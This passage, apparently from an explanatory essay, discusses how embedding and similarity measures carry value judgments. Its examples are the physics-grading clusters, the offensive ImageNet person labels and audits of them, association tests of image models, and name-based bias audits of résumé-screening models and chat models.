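For all the models and transcriptions, solutions in the same cluster tended to have similar marks, but the relationship was modest and not reliable enough to grade by. An additional test with artificial solutions suggested that the embeddings produce groupings like those of physics novices, who sort solutions by surface features instead of the principles behind them. A wrong solution can differ from a correct one by only a sign, and two correct solutions can take completely different routes.

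The study probably tests the embeddings too strictly. Two students can each get half marks for opposite halves of a problem, so even a perfect measure of how similar the physics in their answers is would sometimes disagree with their scores. But this is also a reason not to grade by similarity. The examiners' 85 marking criteria determine which differences count, and a general-purpose embedding does not contain them.

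A developer could train the embedding to match the marks, as Muttenthaler's team did with odd-one-out judgments. The program would then use the examiners' standard instead of whatever standard it had learned from a mixture of human text. Training for agreement with people introduces a human standard in both cases, and the developer has to decide whose. Online workers might group two solutions because they contain the same diagram, while examiners separate them because of the sign. Anyone who knows physics could check much of the examiners' standard. But the examiners also decide how many marks a student should lose for a slip in an otherwise sound argument. That decision is partly about fairness, and a program trained on their marks will apply it to other students.

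## Audits of datasets and systems in use

A program that copies physics examiners' marks gets its standard from people who know the subject, but other programs compare people by standards that come from web pages, old dictionaries and strangers' photographs. Auditors have looked for such standards in dataset labels, learned embeddings and the similarity scores used to rank job applicants.

### The people in ImageNet

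Most researchers who use ImageNet, including SimCLR's designers, use a subset of 1,000 categories. The full collection has about 14.2 million images in 21,841 categories, including 2,832 for kinds of people. Its creators took the category names from WordNet, a database of English words begun in the 1980s. They searched the web for pictures of each category, then paid online workers to confirm that the pictures matched.

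*Excavating AI* (2019), by the researcher Kate Crawford and the artist Trevor Paglen, criticises how the ImageNet dataset labels photographs of people. It lists categories such as "Bad Person", "Kleptomaniac" and "Second-Rater", and describes a child in sunglasses labelled "failure, loser, non-starter, unsuccessful person" and a woman asleep on an aeroplane labelled "snob". Crawford and Paglen also trained a classifier on the person categories alone and let the public upload photographs to see how it labelled them.

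Crawford and Paglen argue that politics enters a training set at every level: the overall scheme, the individual categories and the label on each picture. They make the same argument about a 1998 collection in which ten Japanese women pose seven facial expressions. Lyons, one of the collection's creators, criticized their essay in *Excavating "Excavating AI"* (2020). Crawford and Paglen rely on striking examples, so their essay proves that politically loaded labels exist but not how common they are.

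*Towards Fairer Datasets* (Yang, Qinami and colleagues, 2019) counted the potentially offensive categories of people in ImageNet. Twelve graduate students flagged every category that was offensive in itself, such as a slur, or that could offend when applied to the wrong person. Online workers then rated how easily they could picture each remaining category, from 1 to 5, and the researchers recommended keeping only those that scored at least 4.

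| Categories kept | Number | Images |
|---|---|---|
| All kinds of people | 2,832 | 1,177,284 |
| Not flagged by the students | 1,239 | 577,244 |
| Also easy to picture | 158 | 133,697 |

The second filter deals with a factual problem. No photograph shows whether someone is a philanthropist, and a search for "Bahamian" tends to return people in traditional costume, so a network trained on the results learns to recognize costumes. The network's accuracy does not reveal the problem. When Yang and colleagues trained a network on 143 of the categories, it was 89% accurate on "ancient", meaning a person who lived in ancient times, because many of the pictures showed ancient objects. The ratings are also imperfect, since "daughter" scored 5.0 although nothing visible distinguishes daughters from other girls and women.

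The first filter requires moral judgment. The students flagged "orphan" and "Zen Buddhist", though both labels are true of some people. Someone who thinks a program should never sort people by religion will agree with them about "Zen Buddhist", but a historian cataloguing photographs of monasteries may not. The filtered dataset still depends on judgments about people, but its makers state their criteria. They acknowledge that offensiveness is subjective and changes over time, and they planned to let the public report more categories.

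Labels like these affect similarity because a network that learns to apply "loser" has to find something the photographs of "losers" have in common. The word expresses contempt, so no further facts about the child in sunglasses could show that it was the right label. This is a clear case of value-dependence, but its effect was limited because the popular selection of 1,000 categories includes only three kinds of people (scuba divers, bridegrooms and baseball players). Networks trained on those labels never learned the insults.

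ImageNet's creators took its labels for people, including "loser", from WordNet's nouns, and in 2009 they removed the ones marked as offensive in WordNet. The judgment that some people are losers was "smuggled" in the sense that it entered the dataset by default, without a deliberate decision. When the team announced that it would remove about half the images of people, Crawford and Paglen told The Art Newspaper (2019) that they welcomed this as a first step but doubted that technical corrections would resolve the deeper issues.

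### Associations without labels

Models trained without labels can still learn social patterns. In *Image Representations Learned With Unsupervised Pre-Training Contain Human-like Biases*, Steed and Caliskan (2020) tested SimCLRv2, a successor to SimCLR, and iGPT, which learns by predicting the next pixel. Both had been trained on the 1,000-category version of ImageNet without its labels.

They adapted a test from psychology. In the Implicit Association Test, people sort words or pictures as fast as they can, and most are faster when flowers share a key with pleasant things than when insects do. In 2017 Caliskan and two co-authors replaced reaction times with cosine similarities between word embeddings, and Steed and Caliskan did the same for pictures. Let A be a set of pleasant pictures and B a set of unpleasant ones. The association of a picture w is

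$$s(w,A,B)=\underset{a\in A}{\mathrm{mean}}\cos(w,a)-\underset{b\in B}{\mathrm{mean}}\cos(w,b)$$

If X is a set of flowers and Y a set of insects, the effect size is

$$d=\frac{\mathrm{mean}_{x\in X}\,s(x,A,B)-\mathrm{mean}_{y\in Y}\,s(y,A,B)}{\mathrm{std}_{w\in X\cup Y}\,s(w,A,B)}$$

where std is the standard deviation, a measure of spread. Suppose two flowers have associations of 0.3 and 0.1, and two insects have −0.1 and −0.3. The averages differ by 0.4 and the standard deviation is 0.22, so d is about 1.8. To check for chance, the researchers regroup the flowers and insects in every possible way and count how often a regrouping gives a larger difference.

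Steed and Caliskan ran 15 tests on each model. The table shows five of them, with an asterisk where a difference that large would occur by chance less than 10% of the time.

| Association tested | iGPT | SimCLRv2 |
|---|---|---|
| Flowers pleasant, insects unpleasant | 0.34* | 1.69* |
| Men with career, women with family | 0.62* | 0.74* |
| White people with tools, Black people with weapons | 0.86* | 1.38* |
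| Light skin pleasant, dark skin unpleasant | 1.26* | −0.19 |
| Thin people pleasant, fat people unpleasant | 1.67* | −0.30 |

Of the 30 results, 13 passed this threshold, and chance alone would account for about three. The models had therefore learned some real associations from the photographs. Steed and Caliskan suggest that if White people appear at weddings more often than Black people do, a network can connect whiteness with pleasant scenes even if it is never given the word "wedding". They did not count weddings in ImageNet, and they rely partly on research showing that women are more often pictured in homes or hotels in another web collection.

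Some results depended heavily on the pictures chosen for the test. With six portraits of each group, neither model associated White people with pleasantness more strongly than it did Black people. With 40 pictures of each group, iGPT did (effect size 1.16). The larger sets came from new web searches, so they may have differed from the smaller sets in more than size.

### Criticisms of the association test

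The effect size, d, does not measure how strong an association is in absolute terms. If all four associations in the flower example were a hundred times smaller, d would still be 1.8. *Understanding Undesirable Word Embedding Associations* (2019) shows that with one word in each target set, d is always 2 or −2, its largest possible size, however small the similarities are. It also shows that the choice of words can change whether the result is statistically significant.

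The test can also miss associations. *Evaluating Metrics for Bias in Word Embeddings* (2021) proves that d can be zero even when the embeddings contain associations. For example, if X and Y each contain one strongly male job and one strongly female job, the averages cancel.

Bias scores can also look large by chance. *A Bayesian approach to uncertainty in word embedding bias estimation* (2023) simulated data with no difference between the groups, and about 38% of the samples gave a score at least as extreme as one that had seemed large. Steed and Caliskan's significance test offers some protection. When they randomly shuffled the pictures from the flower test, 10.3% of the results passed the 10% threshold, about the share expected by chance.

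A high score on an association test matters little if it doesn't predict how programs behave. *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias* (2020) found no reliable correlation between such scores and bias in applications. *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings* (2024) repeated the comparison using the same words in both kinds of test. It found moderate to high correlations with bias in identifying whom a pronoun refers to, but little or no correlation with bias in detecting hate speech. Association tests are therefore better at showing that a model has learned a social pattern than at predicting whom it will harm.

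### Résumés that differ only in the name

An audit of rankings avoids that gap by measuring who gets selected. *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval* (Wilson and Caliskan, 2024) simulated an employer searching for the résumés most similar to a job description.

1. They collected 554 résumés and 571 job descriptions in nine occupations.
2. They put a name at the top of each résumé. The first name suggested a Black or White man or woman, and the surname was always Williams, which is about equally common among Black and White Americans.
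3. Three embedding models, all descended from the language model Mistral-7B, turned the documents into vectors.
4. For each job description, the researchers selected the 10% of résumés with the highest cosine similarity.
5. They tested whether one group made up more of the selection than chance would explain.

Each comparison between groups had 27 tests, one for each combination of three models and nine occupations. If a distance measure ignores names, two résumés that differ only in name are at distance zero, so under individual fairness they should have the same chance. The table shows how often each group did significantly better.

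| Groups compared | First group preferred | Second group preferred |
|---|---|---|
| White and Black names | 85.1% | 8.6% |
| Men's and women's names | 51.9% | 11.1% |
| White men's and Black men's names | 100% | 0% |
| White women's and Black women's names | 48.1% | 25.9% |
| White and Black names, equally common | 22.2% | 51.9% |

These percentages are shares of tests, so they do not measure the size of an applicant's disadvantage. The 8.6% figure must be slightly wrong, since two tests out of 27 would be 7.4% and three would be 11.1%.

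The last row makes the others harder to interpret. In the main experiment, the White names appeared about 5.5 times as often as the Black men's names in a large collection of text, roughly the ratio of the two populations in the United States. When the researchers used White names about as common as the Black ones, the preference reversed. The models may therefore have responded partly to how familiar a name was rather than to what it suggests about race. *Epistemic Trustworthiness in Generative AI* (2026) concludes that the audit shows names affect the ranking, but not whether the cause is social associations, frequency or something else.

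Matching names by frequency is also an imperfect control. The researchers matched first names by frequency, but the full name "John Williams" appears 643,330 times in the collection and "Mohammad Williams" appears three times. The count for "May", one of the White women's names, presumably includes the month.

Even if name frequency explains the whole effect, the main result is still harmful, because a qualified applicant with a rare name loses the interview.

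### Newer models

Later studies confirm that names and sex can affect how models assess applicants, but not always in the same direction. *Evaluating and Mitigating Gender Bias in Pre-trained Embeddings for ML-based Recruitment* (2026) tested nine embedding models on biographies. All nine encoded substantial information about gender, and deleting explicit signs of gender did not remove all of it. Wilson and Caliskan cite a study that may explain why, in which women's résumés more often contained words such as "cared" and "volunteered", and men's more often contained words such as "repaired" and "competed".

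*Fine-Tuning Strategy, Not Just Data* (2026) audits embedding models for recommending jobs and candidates, using 99,000 biographies from 28 professions. One of its scores is the average cosine similarity between men's and women's biographies within a profession, and the paper treats a higher average as less bias. This score could mislead on its own, because a model that gave any two biographies a similarity of 0.9 would appear less biased than one that gave any two 0.5, although neither distinguishes men from women.

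Chat models, which answer a question about an applicant instead of comparing vectors, show a different pattern. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) tested 13 of them by asking for a yes or no on résumés that differed in the applicant's name. Only GPT-3.5-turbo, the model behind the early ChatGPT, significantly favoured men, by 1.92 percentage points, and it alone favoured White applicants. Claude 3 Haiku favoured women by 5.80 points, while GPT-5.4-mini showed no clear difference. The researchers think developers' efforts to make models behave well may have shifted preferences towards women and minorities. If so, the newer bias came partly from decisions about how a model should treat people.

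*Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) adds a résumé with no name as a control. Gemini-fast scored one underqualified résumé lower with a name than without one, whether the name was a man's or a woman's, and whether it was Black, Hispanic or White. Comparing two named résumés would miss an effect that both names share. Names are only a rough sign of who someone is. *Bias in the Tails* (2026), which used 320 first names, treats its racial labels as shorthand for what a name signals, not as facts about applicants.

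### Designed, copied and mistaken

Suppose a program ranks a résumé lower when the name on it is Tyrone Williams than when it is Brent Williams. At least three kinds of cause could produce that difference.

- **A designer's judgment.** Someone decided that a difference between people should or should not count. The students who flagged "orphan" made a judgment of this kind. The evidence for it is in instructions, meeting notes and reasons, and usually not in the scores.
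- **A pattern copied from society.** The training texts mention men called Brent in connection with well-paid jobs more often than men called Tyrone. Changing the texts while keeping the training method would change the score.
- **An error.** The score responds to something that has nothing to do with either person, such as how often a word appears. It would remain even if the texts contained no social pattern at all.

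Valentini, Rosati and colleagues (2023), in *The Undesirable Dependence on Frequency of Gender Bias Metrics*, examined two older methods of making word embeddings that tended to show a male bias in common words. The researchers shuffled the words of the texts at random, which destroys any connection between, say, "engineer" and "he". The bias remained, so it came from the measure rather than from what people had written.

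An error can be in the auditor's score or the program's score. Shuffling exposed a fault in a method of measuring bias, and correcting it changes a table in a research paper. If a program ranks résumés lower because the names on them are rare, the fault is in the program's score and harms applicants.

The causes can also combine, because a copied pattern may become a designer's judgment. An employer who doesn't know that the program prefers Brent hasn't made that choice. Once an audit reveals the preference, the employer has to remove it or find a reason to keep it, and a reason such as "it saves money" has to be weighed against the harm to Tyrone.

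### Systems in use

All the résumé studies so far are simulations. They test real models, but researchers built the screening procedure, and no one gained or lost a job. Wilson and Caliskan also call their experiment a simulation in a later article, *Gender, race, and intersectional bias in AI resume screening* (2025), and add that few laws require audits of real hiring systems.

Outsiders rarely get access to commercial hiring systems. In their 2024 paper, Wilson and Caliskan wrote that no one had yet externally audited commercial résumé screening for racial or gender bias. They cite a 2021 audit of a candidate-screening system, done with its maker's cooperation. It found no adverse impact on any group, but its assumptions make the result hard to generalize. An external audit of tools that predict applicants' personalities found that the tools' results were often unstable, but it did not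 examine race or sex.

Search engines are easier to study because anyone can type in a query. Yang and colleagues describe a study in which Kay and others searched for pictures of occupations such as "banker" and found that the results exaggerated the imbalance between men and women shown in employment figures. The study dates from 2015.

Lawsuits may lead to more audits. Derek Mobley sued the software company Workday in 2023, claiming that its screening tools rejected him between 80 and 100 times because of his race, age and disabilities. A judge has ruled that the company must face the case, according to ITPro's *‘The claims in the suit are false’*. Workday denies the claims and says its tools look only at qualifications and leave decisions to employers. Mobley answers that some rejections arrived within minutes, according to National Law Review's *When Artificial Intelligence Discriminates*.

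These are allegations, not measurements, and they do not establish that the software compares vectors. But one claim that the judge refused to dismiss does concern a weighting. It alleges that the tools filter people out by "proxy indicators" such as gaps in employment, which could disadvantage those who have been ill. Whether an employer may count such gaps against people is the same kind of question the bank faced over Ben's years of caring for a parent.

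### Is it only bad data?

One could accept every finding above and still deny that similarity measures carry value judgments. On this view, the bias comes from prejudiced text or photographs in the training data, not from the formula for cosine similarity, and better data would remove it.

There is good evidence that data matter a great deal. *Intrinsic Bias is Predicted by Pretraining Data and Correlates with Downstream Performance* (2025) reports 26 association tests on 131 models of images and text, and according to its title, the training data predict bias. The objection is also right that a copied stereotype need not reflect the designer's values. In Ward's terms, a similarity measure that copies a stereotype may damage something of value even if nobody had a moral reason for choosing it.

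Data are only part of the cause. iGPT and SimCLRv2 learned from the same photographs, yet only iGPT associated light skin with pleasantness. SimCLRv2's training distorts colours, which may have made it less sensitive to skin tone, though the two models differ in other ways too. Wilson and Caliskan's three models derive from the same earlier model, but only one ever favoured Black names in the main comparison, and only one of the others ever favoured women's names. Their developers had trained them further in different ways, partly on different data. The title of *Fine-Tuning Strategy, Not Just Data* makes the same point. The layer from which the vectors are taken also affects the result, and *A Multidimensional Analysis of Social Biases in Vision Transformers* (2023) notes that the right layer depends on the model and how it was trained. Even when engineers make these choices for technical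 reasons, they can change who benefits from a similarity measure.

"Bad data" can also mean either inaccurate data or accurate data that someone finds undesirable. A photograph of an ancient vase labelled as a person is a mistake by any standard, and so is a set of search results that shows a smaller share of women among bankers than there really is. If the results matched the employment figures exactly, a sociologist would call the data good, but a recruiter who wants to reach women might call them bad because they record a situation she is trying to change. Checking the data more carefully would not settle that disagreement.

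The remedy may then be to change the weights explicitly. *National Origin Discrimination in Deep-learning-powered Automated Resume Screening* (2023) found that matching job postings to résumés by embedding similarity favoured some national origins. It proposes identifying terms that reveal an applicant's origin and reducing their weight before comparing the documents. Some of those terms, such as the name of a university with a strong engineering department, may also indicate the applicant's skills. Whoever sets the new weights has to decide how much of that information to give up to reduce the influence of origin.
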